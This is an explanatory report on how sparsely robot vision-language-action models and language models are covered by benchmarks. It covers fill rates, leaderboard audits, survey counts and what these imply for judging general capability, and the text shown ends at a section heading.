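# Sparse benchmark coverage in AI evaluation and the limits it sets on judging general capability

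## What are robot models, benchmarks and coverage?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results for more than 500 models that control robots and found that 81% had a score on only one benchmark.

The models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and train it further on demonstrations, which are recordings of robots carrying out tasks.

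### How a VLA turns an instruction into movement

*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) describes how OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters, controls a robot. The model receives one camera image and an instruction, and outputs seven numbers. Three set how the gripper moves through space, three set how it turns, and one sets whether it opens or closes. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about four times a second until the task ends.

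Other VLAs have more inputs and outputs. Many also receive the robot's own state, which *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides into the joints, the pose of the hand and the gripper. When Kim and colleagues moved OpenVLA to ALOHA, a two-armed robot, the model had to handle three cameras and fourteen joint angles at 25 steps a second.

A robot's embodiment is its arms, hands, joints, cameras and control interface. Embodiment affects performance even without a learned model. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested automatically written programs on fifty tasks with five different robots. The programs succeeded 78.8% of the time on a robot called Aloha-AgileX and 25.1% of the time on the Piper, whose less dexterous arms often have to grasp an object from the side.

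The control interface alone can determine whether a robot succeeds. The same seven numbers can instruct a robot to move its gripper by a certain amount or to a certain position. Choi and colleagues found that confusing the two reduces the success rate to 0%, because the errors add up and the robot drifts off course.

### Fine-tuning and checkpoints

Most VLAs do poorly on a new robot or benchmark after only their initial, broad training. Developers therefore fine-tune them, which means training them further on data for that task or benchmark. This produces a new checkpoint, which is a saved set of the model's weights.

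Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA separately on each of four groups of ten tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark. They used 500 demonstrations per group, tested a checkpoint every 50,000 training steps and reported the best one. Their new training recipe raised the average success rate from 76.5% to 95.3% with the same base model and inputs, and to 97.1% once they added a wrist camera and the robot's state. The 97.1% reported for OpenVLA-OFT is therefore an average across four checkpoints, each trained on demonstrations of the tasks it was tested on. The base model's name alone may not show which checkpoint and training recipe produced a score.

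In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) call a model fine-tuned for one benchmark a specialist and a single checkpoint that runs on all the benchmarks a generalist. OpenVLA-OFT's LIBERO scores come from specialists, as do most other VLA scores, because most of these models need fine-tuning for each benchmark, as Choi and colleagues note.

### One trial, from instruction to pass or fail

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) prints the full definition of one task, "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The simulator loads a kitchen table with a wooden cabinet, a black bowl and a plate, and places the bowl somewhere in a small region of the table. The VLA receives the image and the instruction and begins its cycle.

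Meanwhile, the simulator, which stores the exact position of every object, keeps checking whether the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. When both are true at once, the trial ends as a pass. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a trial failed if it reached 600 steps without meeting both conditions. There is no partial credit, so a robot that opens the drawer and then drops the bowl scores zero, the same as one that never moves. The success rate is the share of trials that pass.

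### Five robot benchmarks

Five simulated benchmarks recur in the VLA literature.

| Benchmark | Robot body | Kind of task | Score reported | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Franka Emika Panda (one arm) | Household objects, drawers and containers | Success rate | 50 attempts per task, 500 per group of ten tasks |
| CALVIN | Franka Emika Panda (one arm) | Five instructions in a row at a desk with blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and lights | Average number of instructions completed, from 0 to 5 | 1,000 chains of five instructions |
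| SimplerEnv | Google Robot or WidowX (one arm each) | Picking, placing and drawers, in imitations of real test scenes | Success rate | WidowX: 24 attempts per task. Google Robot: 75 for picking up a can, 54 for drawers |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Aloha-AgileX (two arms) | 50 tasks for two arms | Success rate, in clean and in randomised scenes | 100 attempts per task in each condition |
| RoboCasa | Wheeled robots with arms, or humanoids, depending on the version | Kitchen tasks | Success rate | 100 tasks, or 24 in a common humanoid version |

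The short entries in such a table leave out a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, meaning whether a robot that learns tasks one after another can still do the earlier ones. VLA developers such as Kim and colleagues do not test this. They train on a group of tasks at once and report the simple success rate on 40 of LIBERO's 130 tasks.

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) sets exact success criteria for each of 34 tasks. For example, a drawer has to move at least 10 cm, and a block has to turn by more than 60 degrees without tipping by more than 30. The robot receives the next instruction only after completing the current one. The usual score, which *Diffusion Trajectory-guided Policy for Long-horizon Robot Manipulation* (2025) calls the average length, is the mean number of instructions completed out of five, so it cannot be averaged with percentage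 scores without conversion.

CALVIN also varies in difficulty. It has four versions of the desk, A to D, which differ in their textures and in where the door, button and switch are. Some developers train on A, B and C and test on D, which is new to the model, while others train on all four. *Chain of World* (2026) uses both set-ups, and Choi and colleagues treat scores from the two as not comparable.

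SimplerEnv is for models that learned from recordings of real robots. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) made simulated scenes that imitate the real test set-ups of two common robots, to give developers a cheap indication of real performance. The starting positions determine the number of attempts. *From Noise to Intent* (2026) lists 25 spots on the table and three orientations for the can, which makes 75 attempts, and nine robot positions for both opening and closing each of three drawers, which makes 54.

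With only 24 attempts per WidowX task, one lucky grasp changes a task's score by about four percentage points, compared with 0.2 points in a LIBERO group of 500 attempts. *GIFT* (2026) repeats every WidowX trial five times because there are so few, which reduces the effect of chance in the robot's behaviour but adds no new starting positions.

A benchmark's software can support more robots than its scores cover. Chen and colleagues ran the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark only on the Aloha-AgileX, although the software supports five two-armed robots and they describe its tasks as "spanning five robot embodiments". A score from that protocol is evidence about one robot, tested first in clean scenes and then with random clutter, lighting, textures and table heights.

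RoboCasa is more a family of tests than a single test. The original *RoboCasa* (2024) has 100 tasks in 120 simulated kitchens, and its successor, *RoboCasa365* (2026), has 365 tasks in 2,500 kitchens. Ye and colleagues use an offshoot called RoboCasa-GR1, which has 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. A RoboCasa score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version and which robot it came from.

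LIBERO and CALVIN use the same kind of robot arm, though the cameras and control settings can differ. A model with scores on both has been tested in two simulators, with different objects and kinds of task, but the second score is weak evidence of how it would do on another robot. SimplerEnv, by contrast, includes two robots in one benchmark. A reader therefore has to count the robots on a model's record separately from the benchmarks.

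### The score matrix

A score matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Each cell holds the model's score on that benchmark, or is empty if nobody has measured it. The invented example below has four models and four benchmarks, all scored in per cent.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | | | |
| Model B | 97 | | | |
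| Model C | | 80 | | |
| Model D | 92 | | 61 | 40 |

Six of the sixteen cells hold a score, so the fill rate is 6/16, or 37.5%. Benchmark coverage is the number of scores in a model's row, which is 1 for models A, B and C, and 3 for model D. The fill rate equals the average coverage (here 1.5) divided by the number of benchmarks (4). Very different patterns of scores can give the same fill rate. For example, the six scores could come from measuring three models on the same two benchmarks and a fourth model on none, and then any two of those three models could be compared on both benchmarks.

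In the example, models A, B and D can be compared only on Benchmark 1. Model C shares no benchmark with the other models, so it can't be ranked directly against them. Averaging each row is misleading. Model B averages 97 and model D about 64, a gap of 33 points, but they are only 5 points apart on the one benchmark they share. Model D's average is low because it includes lower scores from two more benchmarks, where model B has no scores.

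### General capability

The empty cells matter because developers and buyers rarely care about a benchmark for its own sake. They want to know a model's general capability, meaning its expected performance over a stated range of tasks, environments and embodiments. (An environment is the scenes, objects and physics, simulated or real, in which a model works.) Suppose somebody lists *n* settings, each one a combination of task, environment and embodiment, and gives each a weight *p* for how often the robot will face it, with the weights adding up to 1. If *s* is the model's success rate in a setting, its general capability over that range is

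G = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ.

Someone who wants help in a home kitchen would choose a different list and different weights from someone who runs a warehouse, and the same model could come first on one list and last on the other. The average over LIBERO's 40 tasks also fits the definition, but its range is one arm in simulated household scenes. Without a stated range, the claim that a model is "general" is too vague for any test to confirm or refute.

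Developers make the claim because the field aims for generality. Xu and colleagues call general-purpose robots in human environments a central goal of artificial intelligence, and Ye and colleagues describe a shared ambition to build one agent that works across tasks, environments and robots. Developers also have a practical motive, because demonstrations on real robots are slow and expensive to collect, as Chen and colleagues point out. A model that carries its skills over to a new robot or room saves much of that time and money.

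Base models' training partly supports the claim. OpenVLA learned from a million recorded episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a dataset that pools recordings from many robots. But all of OpenVLA's robot data came from single-arm robots, and Kim and colleagues write that VLAs perform poorly on new robot set-ups until someone fine-tunes them. So "generalist" often describes the breadth of a base model's training, while the published score comes from a checkpoint made for one benchmark. Ye and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a single checkpoint that is tested on every benchmark without further training.

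The stricter sense requires more testing. Li and colleagues observe that models with broader abilities need more evaluation to get a faithful estimate of their performance. One well-chosen test can be enough for a model that does one task on one robot, but not for a model that does many tasks on many robots.

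## How many benchmarks is a typical robot model tested on?

The typical robot model has a published score on only one benchmark. This is true of 81% of the models in one collection of results and 69% in a separate one. Coverage seems to be widening, since just over half of the 2026 models in the second collection have scores on two or more benchmarks.

### The March 2026 audit

The 81% comes from a public leaderboard that Choi and colleagues compiled alongside their evaluation software. They started with 1,704 papers that cite at least one of the benchmarks they track. An AI agent (Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6) read the papers and extracted the scores. It matched each score to a standard definition of the benchmark, because papers use the same name for different tests. For example, some papers average LIBERO scores over four groups of tasks and others over five. A person then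 reviewed every entry and resolved the ambiguous ones. This produced 657 scores for 509 models on 17 benchmarks.

| Benchmarks with a score | Share of models | Models (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 412 |
| Two | 13% | 66 |
| Three or four | 5% | 28 |
| Five or more | 0.6% | 3 |

Choi and colleagues give the figures for one benchmark, for three or more (6%) and for five or more. The other rows follow by subtraction. The totals are consistent, since the models with one or two scores account for about 544 of the 657 scores. That leaves about 113 for the other 31 models, or between three and four each on average.

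The 509 models on the leaderboard were tested on a mean of 1.3 of its 17 benchmarks. They have 657 scores out of a possible 8,653, a fill rate of 7.6%. A model needs at least one score to be listed, so the fill rate could not have been lower than 1/17, or 5.9%. Only 148 of the 657 scores are a model's second or later one.

Choi and colleagues did not rerun the tests behind these scores. This matters little for measuring coverage, which depends on whether a score exists, not whether it is correct.

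### How the counting rules affect the 81%

Choi and colleagues call the rows of their table "models" in one place and "configurations" in another, so variants of a model may have their own rows. Suppose a developer tests its main model on three benchmarks and four variants on LIBERO alone. If each variant has a row, four of the five rows have only one score, even though the developer has one well-tested model. Counting variants separately therefore tends to raise the 81% figure.

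Redundant variants would have to be very common to change the finding. If 100 of the roughly 412 single-benchmark rows were redundant, removing them would lower the share of single-benchmark rows from 81% to 76%. For the share to fall to half, about 315 of them, or three in four, would have to be redundant.

Fine-tuning can make a model look more broadly tested than it is, because a row with three scores may combine results from three checkpoints, each fine-tuned for a different benchmark. If every checkpoint had its own row, more than 81% of rows would have a single score. Some of the few models that seem broadly tested may therefore have no checkpoint that was tested on more than one benchmark.

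The 81% also depends on which benchmarks the leaderboard tracks. The leaderboard counts LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Mem, offshoots of LIBERO that test robustness and memory, as separate benchmarks. A model with scores on LIBERO and LIBERO-Pro therefore counts as tested on two, although the robot and most of the scenery are the same, and this lowers the 81%. Benchmarks that the leaderboard does not track can raise the figure, because a model with one tracked and one untracked score appears to have only one. They can also lower it, because a model whose only score is on an untracked benchmark is left out.

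The leaderboard includes some tests on real robots. The release notes, *v0.1.0*, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), which hosts the project, name two shared real-robot benchmarks among those it covers, RoboArena and RoboChallenge. The leaderboard leaves out the tests that developers design for their own laboratories, which are common. For example, *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a model called Hume whose only simulated score is on LIBERO, but whose developers also ran it on three real robots, including a humanoid. Counting such tests would lower the share of models tested in only one setting, but it would add little to the score matrix because other developers rarely repeat them.

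The way Choi and colleagues found papers also leaves out models with no score on any tracked benchmark, such as those whose papers cite none of these benchmarks or whose companies show them only in videos. The 81% is therefore a share of the models with at least one tracked score. Adding the missing models would lower that share, because they have zero benchmarks rather than one, but it would also lower average coverage.

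Extraction errors mostly inflate the share of models with only one benchmark, since a model with two benchmarks is counted as having one if its second score is missed. AI2 warns on the leaderboard's page that AI largely maintains it and that errors are possible. Two days after the first release in March 2026, the maintainers added SimplerEnv results they had missed for Xiaomi-Robotics-0, one of the more widely tested models.

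Choi and colleagues did not publish enough information to estimate the size of most of these effects. Missed scores and separate rows for variants probably make the 81% figure too high for distinct models, though it is probably too low for checkpoints.

### The rebuild of May 2026

The number of models on the leaderboard depends heavily on how the maintainers extract them. In April 2026 the leaderboard listed 512 models and 661 results, almost the same as in March. According to the project's own description, AI2's *vla-evaluation-harness* (2026), a rebuild in May brought it to 1,885 models on 18 benchmarks, drawn from 1,755 papers.

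The number of models had almost quadrupled, while the number of papers had grown by 3%. The maintainers probably took far more models from papers they already had, since the 51 additional papers would have had to contribute about 27 models each to account for the increase. The number of models per paper searched rose from 0.3 in March to 1.1 after the rebuild.

The method had changed in the meantime. In a note on the documentation in *leaderboard*, MilkClouds, the project's core contributor, describes the entries as either curated by hand or produced by an extraction pipeline. The earlier wording mentioned only curation by hand. MilkClouds does not explain in the note which models the pipeline counts that the old method did not.

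The share of models with a single score has probably risen above 81% if the new rows are mostly variants and comparison models that appear in one table of one paper. It may have fallen if the pipeline also found many missing scores for models that were already listed. AI2's description doesn't include the number of results or a new breakdown by number of benchmarks, so the March distribution is still the latest published one.

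### A second count, from a survey of 582 papers

Song and colleagues used a different method, surveying 582 papers on VLAs for robotic manipulation released between January 2023 and May 2026. They began with public reading lists that researchers maintain, added recent papers from Hugging Face's daily selection, and searched Google Scholar for terms such as "generalist robot policy" and for the names of benchmarks.

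They screened the candidates by hand. They dropped papers only about driving, navigation or walking, papers without a closed-loop test (one in which the model's actions change what it sees next), and papers too vague about their tests to classify. For each remaining paper, they recorded which benchmarks it reports results on in the main text, an appendix or the official supplement. They do not describe a second round of coding to measure how often two readers agreed.

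Unlike Choi and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not require papers to cite a tracked benchmark. The two samples still lean the same way, because Song and colleagues used benchmark names as search terms and reading lists favour well-known work.

The survey does not report the number of benchmarks per model, but it can be counted from the score tables in the appendix. Excluding one duplicate row, the tables cover 197 models and eight benchmarks. 136 models (69%) have a score on one benchmark, 46 (23%) on two and 15 (8%) on three or more. Only RoboTron-Mani has five. The fill rate is 17.5%, higher than the leaderboard's mainly because the tables have eight columns instead of 17. The mean is 1.4 benchmarks per model, close to the leaderboard's 1.3.

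These tables generally give each named model one row, so they should contain fewer variants than the leaderboard. That may explain part of the gap between 69% and 81%, though the two collections differ in too many other ways to be sure. The gap is smaller for models tested more broadly. Models tested on three or more benchmarks make up 6% of one collection and 8% of the other, and models tested on five or more make up about half a percent of each.

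The survey's tables contain errors and omissions. One of two models called UniVLA has three scores in the main text but no row in the appendix, and 3D-VLA has a CALVIN score of 44.7, though the maximum is 5. Wrong scores don't affect a count of filled cells, but missing rows and scores do.

The same tables give an idea of how much omitting a benchmark affects the results. They include Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks that neither Choi and colleagues nor AI2's release notes name among the leaderboard's benchmarks. Deleting the Meta-World column leaves three models with one score instead of two, but it also removes eight models that have no other score. In this case the two effects nearly cancel, and the share of models with a score on only one benchmark rises from 69.0% to 69.3%.

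Sorting the 197 models by year shows a change that the overall figure hides.

| Year | Models | One benchmark | Two | Three or more | Share on one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2024 | 25 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| 2025 | 113 | 85 | 21 | 7 | 75% |
| 2026, to May | 53 | 25 | 22 | 6 | 47% |

The drop from 75% to 47% is larger than chance would usually produce with this many models. But the tables cover only part of the literature, and Song and colleagues do not explain how they chose the models, so some of the drop could come from the selection. Most of the growth is in models tested on two benchmarks, and testing on three or more is still unusual.

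The second benchmark is also more likely than before to use a different robot body. Of the 28 models from 2026 with several scores, 15 have a score on RoboCasa or RoboTwin, whose robots differ from LIBERO's single fixed arm, compared with 8 of the 33 such models from earlier years.

### Few scores per model, many on the same benchmark

Song and colleagues found that over 70% of the papers that report simulated tests use LIBERO, SimplerEnv or CALVIN. They add that some of the other papers study things these benchmarks don't cover, such as handling cloth and other soft objects, so the share is higher among papers about rigid objects on a table. Fewer than 30% of the papers use harder benchmarks, with richer scenes, longer tasks or deliberate disturbances.

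A field can have few scores per model and still largely agree on which benchmarks to use. In a score matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, coverage is how full the rows are, and concentration is how unevenly the scores are spread over the columns. If every developer ran one test and most chose LIBERO, the matrix would be nearly empty except for one mostly full column. The survey's tables come fairly close to that.

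| Benchmark | Models with a score | Share of the 197 models | Models with no other score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 101 | 51% | 54 |
| CALVIN | 41 | 21% | 19 |
| SimplerEnv | 41 | 21% | 10 |
| RLBench | 24 | 12% | 23 |
| RoboTwin | 24 | 12% | 12 |
| RoboCasa | 18 | 9% | 5 |
| Meta-World | 15 | 8% | 8 |
| ManiSkill | 12 | 6% | 5 |

In these tables, 139 models (71%) have a score on at least one of LIBERO, SimplerEnv and CALVIN, which fits the survey's figure for papers. But only seven have a score on all three, and more than half of the models with a LIBERO score have no other score in the tables.

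Concentrating tests on a few benchmarks does make it easier to compare models. The 197 models form 19,306 pairs, and in 5,050 of them (26%) both models have a LIBERO score. If developers had spread their single tests evenly over the eight benchmarks, only about an eighth of the pairs would share one. Song and colleagues describe a coordination problem in which researchers benefit from shared benchmarks, but the most widely shared ones no longer separate the best models well. Several models now score above 98% on LIBERO. The survey puts strong recent models at roughly 40–55% on RoboCasa, though its tables include scores as high as 79.2%, and the name refers to several versions of the test.

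Comparisons on more than one benchmark are much rarer. The most common combination is LIBERO and SimplerEnv, and 26 models have scores on both. Those models form 325 pairs, or 1.7% of all model pairs. These are the only pairs for which a reader can directly check whether the better model on LIBERO is also better on SimplerEnv, and even then the two papers may have used different settings.

Some groups of models share almost no benchmarks with the rest. RLBench is a set of 100 simulated tasks, and 23 of the 24 models with an RLBench score have no other score in the tables. The exception, SGRv2, also has a ManiSkill score. No model in the tables has scores on both RLBench and LIBERO, so the scores don't directly show how a leading model on one would rank on the other.

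Testing is even more concentrated by robot body than by benchmark. LIBERO, CALVIN and RLBench all use the Franka Panda arm. Of the 197 models, 101 were tested only on one of these three benchmarks or only on LIBERO and CALVIN. So for about half of the models, every simulated score in the tables comes from the same kind of arm.

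## Are language models covered any better?

Developers test language models on far more benchmarks than they test robot models on, but the benchmarks vary from model to model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 4,493 public scores for 188 language models, or about 24 each, compared with 1.3 each for the robot models on the VLA leaderboard. But the language models' scores are spread over 316 benchmarks, so their score matrix is just as empty as the robot one, with 7.6% of its cells filled.

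### HELM's count in 2022

Language models had this problem before VLAs existed. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) picked 16 core "scenarios", each a task in a particular domain and language, such as answering questions about news articles in English. They looked for published results on these scenarios for 30 prominent models from 12 organisations. The average model had results on 17.9% of the scenarios, or about three of the 16.

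They counted results from anyone, not only the model's developer, and from any kind of test, including those run after fine-tuning. This generous counting raises the figure. But they chose the scenarios themselves, and several had no earlier results for any model, which lowers it. They also included models with no public results at all, such as Yandex's YaLM, whereas both collections of robot results leave such models out.

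The developers of different models had often picked different tests. Liang and colleagues counted 405 datasets used to evaluate more than 40 language models. The original papers for two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no evaluation dataset in common.

To fill the gaps, Liang and colleagues ran the 30 models themselves. They gave every model the same short prompt with five worked examples and left its weights unchanged. Their runs raised average coverage from 17.9% to 96.0% of the core scenarios, or about 461 of the 480 cells. Technical problems with particular models left the other cells empty. The full project, which also included 26 specialised scenarios, took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of GPU time for open ones. Most VLAs need fine-tuning before each benchmark, so filling the robot matrix in the same way would also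 require training many checkpoints.

Running everything under one protocol also made the scores comparable, which many earlier scores were not. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short passage, some developers had reported results after fine-tuning and others from prompting alone. Liang and colleagues found that the details of the prompt could change the same model's accuracy on the same scenario from 30% to 80%. They point out that a single protocol also has a drawback, since a model that does badly with their prompt might do well with another.

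The 96.0% applies to 30 models and 16 scenarios, all in English, at one point in 2022. Zeng and Papailiopoulos later built a matrix of 83 models and 207 tests from HELM's public leaderboard, leaving out the models and tests with few scores. Scores fill 57% of its cells. Much of the decline is probably due to new scenarios, which Liang and colleagues had planned to keep adding along with new models. Older models have no scores on a new scenario until somebody runs them on it.

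### The record in 2026

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few widely discussed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They read the developers' launch posts, technical reports and model cards (short documents describing a model), added every other model mentioned there, and repeated the process until they found no new ones. They then filled some of the gaps from public leaderboards. This method favours prominent models, because a model enters the collection mainly when a developer presents it or compares another model with it.

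A language model can launch with more benchmark scores than most robot models ever get. Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted the language benchmarks in the reports on two Chinese models and found 40 for Qwen3.5 and 43 for Kimi K2.5.

Many of the 316 benchmarks are rarely used, though. The published dataset, Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, includes companies' internal tests, such as OpenAI's investment-banking tasks, which other developers cannot normally run. For at least 15 benchmarks, the only source it cites is ByteDance's model card for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Each rarely used benchmark adds a nearly empty column, which lowers the fill rate without making any model less thoroughly tested.

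The two 7.6% fill rates match by coincidence. One comes from 24 of 316 benchmarks, and the other from 1.3 of 17. A fill rate is only informative alongside the total number of benchmarks.

An August 2026 update supports the same point. By then the collection had grown to 283 models, 712 benchmarks and 8,713 scores. The average number of scores per model had risen from about 24 to 31, but the fill rate had fallen from 7.6% to 4.3% because the number of benchmarks had more than doubled. Some of the added benchmarks are new, and others may be older ones that the first search missed.

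### Raising the fill rate by discarding models

For their analysis, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a smaller and denser matrix. They first merged near-duplicates, such as the same model at different reasoning settings, which left 181 models and 304 benchmarks. They then removed every model with fewer than 15 scores and every benchmark with scores for fewer than eight models. Each removal could push another model or benchmark below its minimum, so they repeated the step until all that remained met the limits. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

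Filtering raised the fill rate from 7.6% to 23.3% without any new test results. The filter removed 97 of the 181 models and 171 of the 304 benchmarks, which shrank the matrix to a fifth of its size but kept 62% of its scores. In the invented four-model example from the first section, requiring at least two scores per model would leave only model D and its three benchmarks. The fill rate would be 100%, but there would be no other model to compare D with.

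Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried several other limits, which they consider equally reasonable.

| Minimum scores per model | Minimum models per benchmark | Fill rate | Scores left | Models left | Benchmarks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.6% | 4,177 | 181 | 304 |
| 10 | 16 | 28.6% | 2,246 | 112 | 70 |
| 15 | 8 | 23.3% | 2,604 | 84 | 133 |
| 15 | 12 | 36.7% | 1,811 | 61 | 81 |
| 15 | 16 | 47.6% | 1,337 | 53 | 53 |
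| 20 | 12 | 47.8% | 1,353 | 41 | 69 |
| 20 | 16 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strictest limits require every model to have at least 20 scores and every benchmark to cover at least 16 models. Removing those that fall short makes others fall short, until nothing is left, so no group of models and benchmarks in the collection meets both limits. Even the second-strictest limits leave more than half of the cells empty.

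Of the 84 models left in the main matrix after filtering, 63 come from five developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Findings from this dense matrix are therefore mostly about well-known models from large developers. Because the sample is not random, the findings may not hold for the models that the filter removed.

Other organisations use similar filters. Epoch AI, a research group that combines benchmark scores into an index of capability, drops models with fewer than four scores. Even that minimum would exclude at least 94% of the models on the VLA leaderboard, since only 6% have three or more scores. A minimum of 15 would exclude every model in Song and colleagues' tables, where the most widely tested model has five.

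### Who reports the scores

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where developers highlight a selection of benchmarks. If so, developers largely decide which benchmark results are reported for their own models.

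Zeng and Papailiopoulos give conflicting figures for how common this is. When describing how they collected the data, they write that roughly half of the scores come from outside the model's developer, but when describing the finished matrix, they write that roughly four in five come from the developer's own materials.

The figures could refer to different versions of the matrix, the first to the full collection and the second to the filtered one. But then more than nine in ten of the discarded scores would have to come from outside the developer, which seems unlikely when so many of the rarely used benchmarks come from developers' own documents. The second figure could instead include scores from rival developers' launch posts, which often list competing models for comparison. About half of the scores would then come from the model's own developer, 30% from its rivals and 20% from leaderboards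 and other third parties.

The higher figure is plausible because Zeng and Papailiopoulos ranked launch posts first and leaderboards last when sources disagreed about a score. The dataset labels the source of every score, so a count could probably show which figure is right. On either figure, about half of the scores or more come from the model's developer.

Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if they come from different sources. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test with identical prompts can change a score by one to three points, and that using different testing software can change it by more than five. Their matrix keeps one score per cell and records the test settings where the source gives them. But unlike HELM's scores, those in the matrix don't come from a common protocol.

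### Old models and new benchmarks

Many of the gaps depend on when a model came out. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compiled a matrix of 39 major models and 14 well-known benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025. Krakauer reports that 42% of the matrix is filled, or about six benchmarks per model. MMLU, an older test of multiple-choice exam questions, has scores for 77% of the models, while SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of fixing bugs in real software, has scores for 21%.

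In this matrix, recent models lack scores on early benchmarks such as HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande. Early models lack scores on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, which did not exist when those models came out. A 2020 model and a 2025 model can each have a fair number of scores but few or no benchmarks in common.

Developers have good reason to drop a benchmark once the best models all score above 90%, because, as Krakauer notes, it can no longer separate them. But dropping it also removes one way to compare new models with older ones, unless somebody runs the older models on the newer tests. VLA developers have kept using LIBERO even though the best models are close to its maximum score. This gives older and newer robot models a shared test, which language models often lack.

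Some benchmarks go out of date by design. AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, has separate columns for 2024, 2025 and 2026 in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix. A model from 2024 will have no score on the 2026 questions unless somebody goes back to test it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also find that developers often report different benchmarks for newer models than for older ones.

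These gaps quickly reduce the number of usable models. To measure how far a single general factor explains the scores, Krakauer needed models with no gaps, and only 19 of the 39 had scores on all five main benchmarks. Krakauer compared periods using four benchmarks, but only four models from September 2024 onwards were available. There was least evidence on the newest models, which are usually the ones people want to know about.

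### Languages other than English

Coverage is much thinner outside English and a few other widely used languages. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks, which draw on 242 datasets in 219 languages. They looked at which tests exist rather than which models have taken them, so their survey gives an upper limit on coverage.

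The tests are sorted into 15 categories, such as translation, coding and mathematics. The ten languages with the most data have tests in a median of 14 categories. The 160 languages with the least data typically have tests in only one to three, all from a single benchmark. A table of these 160 languages against the 15 categories would therefore be mostly empty even if every developer ran every available test.

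The available tests also cover a narrow range of tasks. For the languages with the least data, translation makes up 29% of the tests and sentiment or other classification another 25%. Coding, safety and instruction following make up about 1% each. A good score in one of these languages may show only that a model can translate or classify short texts.

Uppadhyay and colleagues also report that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, but the count they give, 48 of 219, is 22%. At either figure, dozens of languages have no second dataset to check the first against. Of all dataset-language pairs, 56% are translations from English, so a model's scores in two languages may come from the same questions.

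According to *LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), people choosing a model face many combinations of task, model and language for which results do not exist, cost too much to reproduce, or are scattered over papers that used inconsistent conditions. The results that do exist can be very low. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a model built for programming, scored 1.5% on code generation in Nepali in one result collected for the paper.

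Forty scores in English are weak evidence of how well a language model handles Nepali, just as several scores on one robot arm are weak evidence of how well a VLA would control a humanoid. HELM's core scenarios were all in English, so even its 96.0% coverage was limited to one language.

### How many benchmarks two models share

The published totals give a minimum for the average number of benchmarks that two language models share. The average is lowest when the scores are spread evenly over the benchmarks, because popular benchmarks create many more pairs than rare ones. An even spread would give 1.7 shared benchmarks per pair for the full collection of 188 models and 6.9 for the filtered matrix of 84 models, so the true averages are at least that high.

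For robot models, the same average can be calculated exactly from Song and colleagues' tables. It is 0.4.

| | Robot models: VLA leaderboard | Robot models: Song and colleagues | Language models: full collection | Language models: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 509 | 197 | 188 | 84 |
| Benchmarks | 17 | 8 | 316 | 133 |
| Fill rate | 7.6% | 17.5% | 7.6% | 23.3% |
| Average benchmarks per model | 1.3 | 1.4 | 24 | 31 |
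| Average benchmarks shared by two models | Not known | 0.4 | At least 1.7 | At least 6.9 |

Song and colleagues' tables have more than twice the fill rate of the full language-model collection, but the models in them share far fewer benchmarks. Measured by shared benchmarks, language models are better covered.

Comparing many language models at once is harder. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched their filtered matrix for the largest groups of models with scores on the same benchmarks. They found 42 models that share four benchmarks, but only 11 that share seven, 7 that share ten and 6 that share thirteen. The average model has 31 scores, so most of the scores developers report for a model cannot be used to rank it within a large group.

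Robot models have far fewer benchmarks in common than language models do. In Song and colleagues' tables, at least 60% of the possible pairs of models share none.

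## Why are most robot models tested on only one benchmark?

Most robot models are tested on only one benchmark mainly because adding a second usually means setting up new software, finding the right settings and training the model again. Conference reviewers also reward strong results on a few established benchmarks. Some developers may leave out benchmarks on which their models do badly, but for robot models this is only a suspicion.

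### Incompatible software

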